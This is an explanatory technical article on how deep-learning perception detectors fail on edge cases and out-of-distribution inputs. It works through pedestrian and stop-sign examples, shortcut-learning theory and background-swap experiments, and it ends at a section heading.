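# Edge cases and out-of-distribution failures in deep-learning perception, with examples from pedestrian and stop-sign detection

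## What are edge cases and out-of-distribution inputs?

A perception system is the part of a machine that turns camera, lidar and radar signals into a list of objects with classes and positions. (Lidar measures distance with laser pulses.) In a self-driving car, the list might include a pedestrian eleven metres ahead, two parked vans and a stop sign. The system relies largely on a detector, a model that marks objects in an image or a lidar point cloud and gives each a class and a confidence score. The detector is a deep neural network, a long chain of adjustable numerical functions. Its behaviour comes from a large collection of examples that people have labelled, rather than from a written description of what a pedestrian looks like.

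Detectors built this way do well on scenes like those in their training data but can do badly on others. An edge case is a rare situation that a system's makers did not design or train it to handle well. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input differs from the training data in its objects, its conditions or their combination. The two categories overlap but are not the same, and authors disagree about how to define them. Pedestrians and stop signs make good examples because each has a usual place, at a crosswalk or on a post, but sometimes appears elsewhere.

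### From camera frame to brake

A car's forward-facing camera captures a frame of a person stepping off the kerb, with a stop sign at the corner beyond. The frame reaches the computer as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classic design, in which the frame then passes through separate modules. Perception finds the objects, prediction forecasts where they will go, planning chooses a path for the car, and control turns that path into steering and braking.

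The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, documented one such system in detail after an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. When these detected an object, the software tracked it, calculated its heading and speed, and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". The software then generated several possible paths for the object, using its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was generally to follow that lane. The software assigned no goal to an object classified as "other" and treated it as stationary. It also assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could still use the person's measured speed to predict that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.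 If a predicted path met the car's own, the car changed its plan, usually gradually.

The software had separate rules for hard braking. It treated a situation as an emergency when avoiding a collision would require a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (about seven tenths of gravity), or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or while the human operator took over. Uber told the investigators it added the delay because it was worried about false alarms.

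Engineers chose those limits and wrote them down. Designs of this type use learned models mostly in the early stages, for detection and classification, while written rules matter more in the later stages that lead to braking. The division isn't strict, since any module may mix machine learning with older signal processing, as Nebot and Berrio Perez point out. But because classification comes first, every later rule works on the label it receives. If the classifier labels a walking person "other", the path predictor treats that person as stationary.

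A stop sign requires fewer processing steps because the system doesn't need to predict its path. In Uber's car, the forward camera recognised signs, and a prerecorded map of the route also included them. If a sign is installed after the route was mapped, the planner receives information about it only from the detector.

Newer systems rely more on learned components and less on hand-written rules. Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced the whole chain from camera to steering and brakes with a single neural network, removing thousands of lines of hand-written code, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Waymo's robotaxis use a more structured system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned encoder that fuses sensor signals into objects and their attributes, a learned decoder that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates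 paths for the car, and a separate layer that verifies those paths. That layer also uses AI and checks each path against physical limits and traffic law, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Both designs are sometimes called "end-to-end", a term that the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls overloaded. With either design, the car still has to register the pedestrian, and a check that works from a list of objects cannot protect a person missing from that list.

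### What training rewards

Training means adjusting the network's internal numbers, its parameters, until its outputs match the labels. Each example pairs an input x, such as an image, with a label y. A loss function ℓ gives a number for how wrong the network's output f(x; θ) is on that example, where θ stands for all the parameters together. Training looks for the θ that makes the average over all n examples small:

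L(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

For classification, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. It is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. A detector's loss also includes a term for how far the predicted box is from the true one.

The average gives every example the same weight, and so it weights every *situation* by how often it occurs. Suppose that n₁ of the training pedestrians are on crosswalks and n₂ are in the middle of a block. The formula then splits into

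L = (n₁/n) · L₁ + (n₂/n) · L₂

with L₁ and L₂ the average losses in the two groups. Take an invented set of 10,000 pedestrians, 9,900 of them on crosswalks and 100 midblock. If the network raises the probability it gives to "pedestrian" on the crosswalks from 90% to 92%, the overall loss falls by about 0.022. If it instead raises the midblock figure from 15% to 60%, which is the difference between missing most of these people and finding most of them, the overall loss falls by only 0.014. A large network need not choose, and may well fit both groups. The weights describe how hard training pushes in each direction, and the push towards the rare group is weak.

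The loss also doesn't depend on how the network arrives at an answer. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) uses the word "cue" for any factor that varies across the data, such as shape, colour or background. For recognising a car, the car's body is a causal cue, while a highway behind it is a spurious one. A spurious cue, or spurious correlate, is a feature that accompanies a label in the training data but does not make the label true, such as crosswalk stripes for "pedestrian" or a metal post for "stop sign". A decision rule that relies on such a feature is called a shortcut. It works on familiar data but fails when the correlation breaks. Mucsányi and colleagues note that nothing in ordinary training prevents a model from using spurious cues alone, and that such a model can still score well on test data from the same source.

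### Counting what a detector finds

A detector usually gives each detection a confidence score from 0 to 1. The system acts on detections that score above a chosen cut-off, called the confidence threshold, and discards the rest. For example, a hypothetical test might contain five pedestrians, and the detector might produce six detections labelled "pedestrian". A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps a real pedestrian's box enough, often by at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

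| Confidence | What was there | Recall down to this row | Precision down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Pedestrian | 1/5 | 1/1 |
| 0.91 | Pedestrian | 2/5 | 2/2 |
| 0.85 | Litter bin | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| 0.72 | Pedestrian | 3/5 | 3/4 |
| 0.55 | Shadow | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| 0.40 | Pedestrian | 4/5 | 4/6 |

The fifth pedestrian produced no detection at all, so changing the threshold can't help find that person. With the threshold at 0.5, the system keeps the top five rows, which include three of the five people. Its recall, the share of the objects present that it detects, is therefore 60%. The two people it misses are false negatives. Its precision, the share of detections that are correct, is also 60%, because the bin and the shadow are false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 detects one more person and raises recall to 80%. In a busier scene, the lower threshold would also let in more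 bins and shadows, and a car that brakes for every shadow is dangerous too.

Average precision (AP) summarizes the detector's performance over all thresholds. In its simplest form, it adds up the precision at each row where the detector finds a new pedestrian, counts zero for each pedestrian the detector never finds, and divides by the number of pedestrians. Here that gives (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0) / 5, or about 0.68. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the curve. A false negative in one frame does not necessarily make the car fail, because a tracker can carry an object across a gap of a frame or two. The tracker may not be able to compensate if the detector misses the same person in frame after frame.

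### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

People say "the system had never seen anything like it" about at least four situations. The examples below assume a detector trained mostly on American streets.

| What is unfamiliar | Pedestrian | Stop sign | Edge case? | OOD input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare condition that is in the training data | A person in heavy rain at night, in a few hundred images out of a million | A sign half covered in snow, in a few dozen images | Yes, if the system handles it badly | Strictly, no |
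| A kind of object absent from the data | A wheelchair user, where the data contain none | Japan's stop sign, a red triangle pointing down | Yes, where it is rare | Yes |
| A familiar object in an unfamiliar setting | An adult crossing midblock, where the training pedestrians keep to crosswalks and pavements | An octagon on a stop arm, the folding sign on the side of a school bus | Yes, where it is rare | Yes, through the combination |
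| A changed frequency of familiar things | The same sorts of pedestrian, but half of them after dark instead of one in twenty | The same signs, at most corners instead of a few | No | No single image is; the mix has shifted |

The training data includes rainy nights, but they carry little weight in the average. The wheelchair user is a harder case because the training data has no examples of one. The detector may still recognize the person by their resemblance to seated or standing people, but this was not tested during training.

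A pedestrian crossing midblock is hard to classify because the person and the road are both familiar and only the combination is new. Whether this counts as unfamiliar depends on the model. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) argue in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that a known object in an unusual place behaves like an unknown object if the model depends on location, and is not a special case if it doesn't. That seems right, and it means that nobody can tell from the image alone. Mucsányi and colleagues give a similar example, in which a system that has learned to recognise two coworkers is shown one of them wearing the other's jacket, and will name the wrong person if it was relying on the jacket.

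A detector's score can fall when the mix of images changes, even if no new kinds of image appear. Suppose a detector finds 95% of pedestrians by day and 70% at night. Its recall is about 94% on data where 5% of pedestrians appear at night, but 82.5% in a district where half do. This is the simplest case of distribution shift, a difference between how often things occur in training and in use.

A car's operational design domain is the manufacturer's description of where it may drive, which does not determine which edge cases or out-of-distribution inputs it will meet. Uber's domain for Tempe, as the NTSB records it, allowed premapped urban and rural roads at up to 45 mph, by day or night, and excluded heavy rain and snow. None of those limits concerns where a pedestrian may appear. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous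 Systems*, distinguish the domain on paper from the region that the model has learned. Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a car made for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign that occurs in only a few training images is inside the domain, but the model may never have learned it, so they count it as out-of-distribution *for the model*. This definition is broader than the strict one in the table.

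### Disagreements over the two terms

"Edge case" has a narrow definition and a broad one. The British standards body BSI's vocabulary *Edge case* (2022) limits the term to a single rare but plausible parameter value, such as exceptionally thick fog, and calls a combination of such values a "corner case". The survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) gives a variant in which a corner case combines conditions that are each normal, such as moderate rain, a curve, dense traffic and sudden braking. It also finds that authors often use the two terms interchangeably. Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, asks in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, among reflected red lights, is an edge case for a robotaxi. Under the BSI definition, the answer depends on whether the raincoat and the lights count as separate parameters.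 The broad definition, which includes combinations, avoids this question and suits perception better, because a detector receives the whole image at once.

*Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) defines an edge case broadly as a rare situation that needs specific design attention and that the design process has not captured. Rarity here depends on the size of the fleet, since something that one car meets once in a century will happen about a hundred times a year across ten thousand cars. A situation also stops being an edge case under this definition once engineers have identified and handled it. Schmidt and colleagues similarly define a corner case relative to the training data, as an input and label whose probability under that data is close to zero, p(x, y) ≈ 0. No two camera frames are identical, so "close to zero" has to mean that the data contain nothing much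 like it. It stops being a corner case once examples of it are added to the training set. They point out that an earlier scheme, based on examples, lists the traffic jam as an anomaly, although some commercial systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams.

The meaning of "out-of-distribution" varies even more. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) applies the term to any test data whose distribution differs at all from that of the training data, which would include the busier night-time district. Many authors divide these differences into covariate shift and semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same, as when the cat-and-dog classifier in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) trains on photographs and is tested on cartoons. Semantic shift is defined less consistently. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution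 Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses it to mean the arrival of new categories, such as a bicycle for a system that has no bicycle class, whereas *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* defines it as a change in the relation between inputs and labels. The midblock pedestrian doesn't fit either sense of semantic shift well, because "pedestrian" is an existing category and the person is still a pedestrian.

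Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, distinguish four meanings of the term and warn that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. For example, a detector that works well in fog may still fail on stop signs on buses.

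## Why does a network rely on the crosswalk and not only on the person?

In most street data, people on foot appear on crosswalks far more often than litter bins and shadows do. A network estimating whether a shape is a person will therefore do better on that data if it also uses the crosswalk's stripes. An invented example shows how much the stripes help, and how relying on them can cause errors on a different street.

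Suppose a training set has 1,000 images with a pedestrian and 1,000 without. A crosswalk appears in 950 of the pedestrian images and in 50 of the others. Its presence then favours "pedestrian" by 19 to 1, and its absence counts against "pedestrian" by the same factor. Now take a dim figure whose appearance, on its own, favours "pedestrian" by 5 to 1. The two classes are equally common, so the odds start at 1 to 1. If the cues are independent within each class (people look no dimmer on crosswalks than off them), Bayes' rule multiplies the odds together:

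With a crosswalk: 1 × 5 × 19 = 95 to 1, a probability of 0.99

Without a crosswalk: 1 × 5 × 1/19 = 5 to 19, a probability of 0.21

On streets where a crosswalk gives no information about whether a person is there, the correct odds are 5 to 1, a probability of 0.83. The figure in the image has the same pixels in all three cases, but a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5 reports it at the crosswalk and discards it in the middle of the block.

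Counting gives the same numbers. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pedestrians are this dim, and 20 of the images without a pedestrian contain something that looks nearly the same.

| Dim shapes in the training data | Pedestrians | Other things | Share that are pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a crosswalk | 95 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Away from a crosswalk | 5 | 19 | 0.21 |
| All of them | 100 | 20 | 0.83 |

With the usual logarithmic loss, a network scores best when its outputs match these shares. If it ignores the crosswalk and gives every dim shape 0.83, its average loss on the 120 shapes is 0.45. If it uses the crosswalk, the loss drops to 0.15, so training favors using it. In that data, 0.21 is the correct output for a dim shape with no crosswalk. But if the network is moved to a district with no crosswalks and shown the same 100 pedestrians and 20 other shapes, it gives all of them 0.21. It then misses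 every pedestrian at a threshold of 0.5, and its average loss is 1.35.

Networks usually add up weighted evidence in their last step and convert the sum into a probability. The dim figure adds ln 5, or about 1.6. A crosswalk adds ln 19, or about 2.9, and its absence subtracts the same amount, so the crosswalk outweighs the person. A clear figure in daylight might favour "pedestrian" by 1,000 to 1, and it would still get a probability of 0.98 without a crosswalk. Context mainly decides the outcome when the object itself gives weak evidence, as it does at night, at a distance or behind a parked car. Context can also cause false alarms. A bin whose appearance favours "not pedestrian" by 5 to 1 gets 0.79 if it stands on a crosswalk. The factor of 19 comes from the collection of images, so a different collection would give a different weight.

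Bayes' rule explains why a network would use the crosswalk when the person is hard to see, but when the person's appearance settles the label, the crosswalk adds almost nothing. Experiments and theory both suggest that a well-trained network will often rely on it anyway.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish between a feature's predictivity and its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability covers the factors that make a network more likely to use the feature than its predictivity justifies, such as being large in the image or easy to extract.

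To vary predictivity and availability independently, they built artificial data from two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Each number tends to be positive for one label and negative for the other. A predictivity of 0.9 means that the number's sign matches the label 90% of the time. They multiplied each number by an amplification factor, placed the result along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and added the two vectors to make the network's input. Raising the shortcut's amplification makes it more available without changing its predictivity.

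After training on 3,200 such examples, each network classified a grid of 900 test points covering all combinations of the two numbers. Hermann and colleagues used its answers to compute how far it relied on the shortcut, then subtracted the reliance of a statistically optimal classifier. The subtraction matters because the two features were correlated, so even an optimal classifier makes some use of the weaker one.

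When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks favoured the more available one. With enough amplification, they favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers and was stronger in networks with nonlinear units, which practically all modern networks have, than in linear ones. Hermann and colleagues also proved, for a simplified two-layer network and with several approximations, that a linear network has no such bias, while a network of ReLUs (units that output zero for any negative input) always favours the more available of two equally predictive features.

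The researchers then tested image classifiers. In the first test, the two features were the colours of a circle and a square, and a standard image network, ResNet-18, relied too much on whichever shape covered more pixels. When the shortcut shape was four times as large, the bias persisted even if its colour predicted the label less well than the other shape's. Another test used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As the researchers made the background more predictive too, accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or removing the background's colour all raised accuracy on those birds again.

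A crosswalk has several of the properties that raised availability in these tests. It spans the road, its stripes repeat, and it has strong contrast, whereas a pedestrian forty metres away covers few pixels. Networks probably pick up the stripes more easily than the person, though that is an inference from tests on birds and circles. The task also differs, because Hermann and colleagues trained classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, while the box term in a detector's loss pushes the detector towards the person's outline.

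### Why the exceptions do not correct the rule

In the invented example, a network can correctly classify every training pedestrian, including those away from crosswalks, and still rely on the crosswalk. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) show why in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. They studied only tasks that ought to be easy, in which the object alone determines the label and a simple boundary separates the classes, and still found two ways for training to go wrong.

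The first, called geometric skew, concerns the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps that reduce the loss, gradually approaches this classifier when the model is linear and the classes are separable. Consider an example with invented numbers. One feature measures how much a shape looks like a person and can be negative or positive. Another is +1 with a crosswalk and −1 without. The hardest training pedestrian on a crosswalk, perhaps half hidden, has a shape value of only 0.2. The hardest one away from a crosswalk has a value of 1, because there are few such images and none is very hard. Non-pedestrians have the same values with the signs reversed.

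| Example | Looks like a person | Crosswalk | Score using appearance only (weight 5) | Score using both (weights 1.67 and 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pedestrian on a crosswalk, in training | 0.2 | +1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clear pedestrian midblock, in training | 1 | −1 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Hard pedestrian midblock, not in training | 0.2 | −1 | 1.0 | −0.33 |

Both sets of weights classify the whole training set correctly. Using appearance alone takes a weight of 5, while combining it with the crosswalk takes weights with a total size of about 1.8. The max-margin classifier is the one with the smaller weights, so it uses both. It relies on the crosswalk for the hard cases in the majority and puts just enough weight on appearance to classify the few exceptions correctly. As a result, it misclassifies a midblock pedestrian who is also hard to see, even though it made no errors in training.

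What drives this is that fitting many examples takes larger weights than fitting few. Nagarajan and colleagues measured that growth on standard image sets but did not explain it, beyond suspecting that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions by appearance alone, divided by the size needed to fit everything that way. Their theorem, with the spurious feature scaled to ±1, bounds the weight w that the feature receives:

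1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

When the exceptions are as numerous and varied as the other examples, r approaches 1 and the upper bound goes to zero. The lower bound approaches 1 as the exceptions become few and r becomes small. Once r is below 1/16, w exceeds 0.5, so flipping the feature moves the score by more than 1, enough to misclassify the examples nearest the boundary.

The other failure, statistical skew, comes from stopping training after a finite time. At the start, every example has about the same loss, so the first steps move the weights along a plain average over the data. If the crosswalk agrees with the label in a fraction p of the examples, that average increases the crosswalk's weight in proportion to p − (1 − p), which is 0.9 when p is 0.95. Later steps would remove the excess, but the gradients shrink as the network fits the examples well. The crosswalk's share of the output falls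 in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, and more slowly for stronger correlations. At that rate, the share remaining at t = 1,000 is not halved until t = 1,000,000.

To test this on neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious marking that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then duplicated the images in the first copy until they outnumbered those in the second ten to one. Duplicates add no information and do not change the geometry, yet networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the marking. Street data come largely from video, where consecutive frames are nearly identical, so hours of footage of the same busy crosswalks may have a similar effect.

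Nagarajan and colleagues do not claim to have found the only causes. In one of their experiments, most training photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, with no correlation between tint and animal. A ResNet's accuracy still fell by roughly 20% or more when every test photograph had the green tint. They traced this to a relation between the label and the difference between two colour channels, which nobody would notice by looking.

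### What the 2026 analyses add

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that preventing the network from enlarging its margins would not stop it from relying on the crosswalk, so the preference for small weights is not the whole explanation. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. For very wide networks, the kernel stays fixed during training, and learning can be split into separate patterns, the kernel's eigenfunctions. The error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

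Lim and colleagues worked this out for a linear network on data that falls into clusters, such as "pedestrians on crosswalks" and "pedestrians midblock". Patterns that point towards the large clusters have the large eigenvalues. They also keep more influence after training has finished, and how much more depends on the spread of the data. For clusters whose centres are at right angles and one unit from the origin, their formula gives a cluster with a share π of the data a weight of π / (σ² + π), where σ² is the average variance within clusters. With the shares from the crosswalk example, 47.5% and 2.5%, the large cluster gets about 13 times the weight of the small one if the variance is 1, but the two weights are nearly equal if it is 0.001. Real pedestrians vary greatly in clothing, posture and lighting, so street data is closer to the high-variance case.

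They then examined a known remedy that limits the margins by penalising large outputs. As the penalty grows, the decision boundary approaches the one that squared-error training would give, and the large clusters still dominate it, so the max-margin effect is only one of several causes. The proofs cover linear networks and idealised clusters. A feature with a weak signal can also have a small eigenvalue and still strongly influence the final output, which weakens the case for using the kernel as a diagnostic. Lim and colleagues found, as expected, that the shortcut label was more available than the true one in a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. But they identified the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, which weakens this evidence.

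*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a nonlinear network directly. The true label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input predicts it alone, but a third input agrees with the label most of the time. The network learns to use the third input first, and exponentially fast. Once it confidently classifies the majority of examples, where the third input agrees with the label, those examples produce little gradient and learning of the true rule stalls. If exceptions are vanishingly rare, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and to zero on the exceptions.

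In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with more exceptions, the network eventually learns the true rule but keeps the shortcut in a separate group of units. In a simplified version of the model, the shortcut's contribution settles at ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is now the fraction of exceptions. At 5% this is ln 19, exactly the weight from the crosswalk calculation. The true rule's contribution then grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). Cutting the exceptions from 5% to 1% makes this growth about three times slower, and cutting them to 0.1% makes it about twenty times slower.

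Theoretical results differ on whether training favours shortcuts. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that training on the full dataset at every step favours shortcuts, while training on small random batches, the usual practice, favours core features. LaBonte and Muthukumar also use batches, but their proof requires very large ones, which behave more like the full dataset. The two results may therefore be compatible. I'd put more weight on the experiments, in which networks trained in the ordinary way still relied on shortcuts.

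### From crosswalks to signposts

A stop sign usually stands on a post at the side of the road, within a narrow range of heights and close to a junction. Each of these features could serve as a cue, as the crosswalk does. But they nearly always occur together, so the post, the height and the roadside position combined provide little more evidence than one of them alone. If each favoured "stop sign" by 5 to 1 and they were independent, together they would favour it by 125 to 1. Because they occur together, the training data also hardly determine how a network should divide the weight among them.

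The stop sign on a school bus's arm, often out in the roadway, lacks all three. If the arm is fully extended and the red face is clear, the network may recognize the sign from its appearance alone, as it does the pedestrian in daylight. If the arm is half open, far away or seen at an angle, the network could miss the sign without the usual surroundings.

For stop signs, availability favours the object over its context. Designers made the sign conspicuous, with a saturated colour, a unique outline and large lettering, whereas the post is a thin grey line. By Hermann and colleagues' reasoning, the octagon should be easier for a network to use than the post, so networks should depend less on context for signs than for pedestrians. Measuring how much either kind of detector depends on context requires experiments that change the surroundings and leave the object unchanged.

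### The case for using context

On familiar streets, a detector makes more errors if it ignores the surroundings. The invented training data contains 120 dim shapes, of which 100 are pedestrians. With a threshold of 0.5, a detector that uses the crosswalk finds 95 of the pedestrians and raises one false alarm. A detector that ignores the crosswalk gives every shape a score of 0.83, so at the same threshold it finds all 100 pedestrians but raises 20 false alarms. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would remove the false alarms, but the detector would then miss every pedestrian.

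*Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) notes that humans, too, often identify an object from its background when the object is hidden or ambiguous. The paper argues against classifying features as good or bad for every situation. A car should not follow the car in the next lane through a red light, but if that car brakes at a crosswalk, it may be braking for a pedestrian whom the first car's sensors cannot detect. It would therefore be dangerous for a model to always ignore the other car's speed or to always copy it. Context also matters for stop signs. A sign lying in the back of a lorry or printed on a billboard has the right colour and shape but does not apply to traffic, and only its surroundings show that.

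Removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the feature adds no information. Khani and Liang (2020) show this with a small example in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. The true answer is 2a + 2b, and the single training example has a = 1 and b = 0, so it contains no evidence about b. A model restricted to a and b learns 2a and gives b no weight. A model that also receives a spurious feature, equal to a + 1.5b, can fit the example with smaller weights by giving a and the new feature a weight of 1 each. It then predicts 2a + 1.5b, which is closer to the truth. If the spurious feature were a − 3b instead, using it would make the predictions worse. Whether removal helps therefore depends on how the feature relates to parts of the problem that the training data do not cover.

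Khani and Liang tested models that judged whether a person in a celebrity photograph was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Removing the earrings lowered average accuracy, but a model that kept them lost much of its accuracy when the researchers changed that feature at test time. They also found that removing another spurious feature, hair colour, made the model more sensitive to earrings. Similarly, a network trained on images of stop signs with the posts erased might rely more on the signs' height and position.

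### When reliance becomes a fault

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a shortcut precisely by splitting a model's input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks during training, but not in deployment. By this definition, the crosswalk is spurious only on streets where the stripes no longer help determine whether a figure is a person once its appearance is taken into account.

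If a thousand images are labelled "pedestrian" and nearly all show crosswalks, the labels fit "a person" and "a person at a crosswalk" almost equally well, so they don't determine which one the network should recognise. Mucsányi and colleagues stress that a task is not inherent in the data and that people define it by deciding which factor they want recognised in use.

A network's reliance on a shortcut such as the crosswalk can therefore cause errors for two different reasons. In the Bayes calculation, the model reproduces its training data faithfully, but that data does not match the street. In the experiments of Hermann and colleagues, the model relies on the shortcut more than even its training data justifies, so better-matched data would reduce the problem but might not remove it.

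A car can also miss people when neither has happened. Suppose the street matches the training data exactly, with 5 pedestrians among every 24 dim shapes away from crosswalks. Under the formal definition there is no shortcut here, since the crosswalk is still informative, and 0.21 is the right probability for each shape. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 still discards all five people. If missing a pedestrian is more than 3.8 times as bad as a false alarm (19 divided by 5), the car should respond to a shape at 0.21, and almost anyone would put the ratio far higher. It can respond only if the planner receives the low-confidence detection, or if the threshold reflects how much worse a missed person is than a false alarm.

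## How much do detectors depend on an object's surroundings?

To measure how much a detector depends on context, researchers can cut an object out of a photograph, paste it into another scene and run the detector on both pictures. The object looks nearly the same in both, so if the detector finds it in only one, the cause must be either the new surroundings or the editing. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) ran this test on five detectors in *ContextShift*. All five missed many more objects after the change of scene, and they mostly reported nothing rather than something wrong.

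### Swapping the background

The objects came from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs that researchers commonly use to compare detectors. The new backgrounds came from Places365, about 1.8 million photographs sorted into 365 kinds of scene. Zlotnikov and colleagues kept only backgrounds with no detectable objects in them, then softened the edges of each cut-out and adjusted its brightness to match the new background. The main test used 1,079 photographs, each with one labelled object, and covered 30 of COCO's 80 classes, including "person", "bus" and "traffic light" but not "stop sign".

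To rank the backgrounds, they needed a measure of how well a scene suits an object. They chose normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often the two occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

NPMI(o, p) = log₂[ P(o, p) / (P(o) · P(p)) ] / ( −log₂ P(o, p) )

Here P(o) is the share of images that contain the object, P(p) is the share that show the scene, and P(o, p) is the share that do both. The score is −1 if the object and scene never occur together, 0 if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and +1 if neither occurs without the other. Pizza scores +0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with the inside of a pub and −0.18 with a zen garden.

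Even a strong association gets a modest NPMI when the object is as common as a person. Suppose that 20% of all images contain a person, 1% show a crosswalk and 0.8% show both. People and crosswalks then appear together four times as often as they would by chance, but their NPMI is only 0.29. If every crosswalk image had a person in it, the NPMI would still be only 0.35, because people also appear in many images without crosswalks.

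The detectors included Faster R-CNN, an older design that proposes regions and then classifies them; YOLO26, which is built for speed; and three newer transformer-based models. The table shows the changes from the original photographs, averaged over the range of compatibility.

| Detector | Missed objects | False alarms | All detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | −44% |
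| D-FINE | +152% | −33% | −31% |
| YOLO26 | +159% | −48% | −36% |
| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% | −43% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | −35% |

These percentages are relative to each detector's misses on the original photographs. A detector that missed 5 objects in 100 before the swap would miss between 9 and 10 after a 90% rise, and about 16 after a 227% rise. Average precision fell much less, by 7% to 22%.

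I'd interpret the fall in false alarms cautiously, because the new backgrounds had been filtered to exclude those with detectable objects. They probably contained fewer things a detector could mistake for an object, which would explain some of the fall in total detections. The filter can't explain the rise in misses, since an emptier scene should, if anything, make the one remaining object easier to find.

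Zlotnikov and colleagues also ran the swap on 4,952 COCO photographs, most of them with several objects, and followed one randomly chosen object in each. Misses rose by between 24% and 72%. The smaller increases don't necessarily mean that context matters less in busy scenes. A detector probably misses more objects in a crowded photograph even before the swap, so the same number of extra misses is a smaller percentage increase.

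### Fewer candidates, not lower confidence

In the invented crosswalk example, the detector still found a dim figure away from the stripes, but with lower confidence. Zlotnikov and colleagues tested whether real detectors fail in this way. They counted an object as having a candidate if the detector produced any box that overlapped the object by at least half and had a confidence of 0.01 or more. They then compared the share of objects with a candidate before and after the swap, as well as the confidence of the best candidate for objects that had one both times.

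| Compatibility of object and scene (NPMI) | Objects with a candidate | Confidence of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

In the least suitable scenes, the detector no longer produced a candidate detection for more than a fifth of the objects that previously had one, while the confidence of the remaining candidates barely changed. Lowering the confidence threshold recovered some of the missing objects, but a substantial gap remained even when the threshold was close to zero.

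The comparison is biased, though, because an object whose best score drops from 0.60 to 0.005 counts as a lost candidate and is left out of the confidence average. The average therefore covers only objects the detector still handled fairly well. Even so, the distribution of scores supports the authors' reading. A general drop in confidence should have left many objects with middling scores, but most of the affected objects went straight to zero. For a self-driving car, the difference between "no candidate" and "a candidate at 0.005" hardly matters. Passing low-confidence detections to the planner helps only if the detector produces them.

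When the researchers replaced the scene with an artificial background, both the number of candidates and confidence fell. A solid colour reduced candidates by 2.8% and confidence by 3.0%, while blurry random patterns reduced them by 8.4% and 6.3%. The finding that candidates fall without a loss of confidence therefore applies to natural scenes, and may not hold for every change of context.

### A more typical scene helps only up to a point

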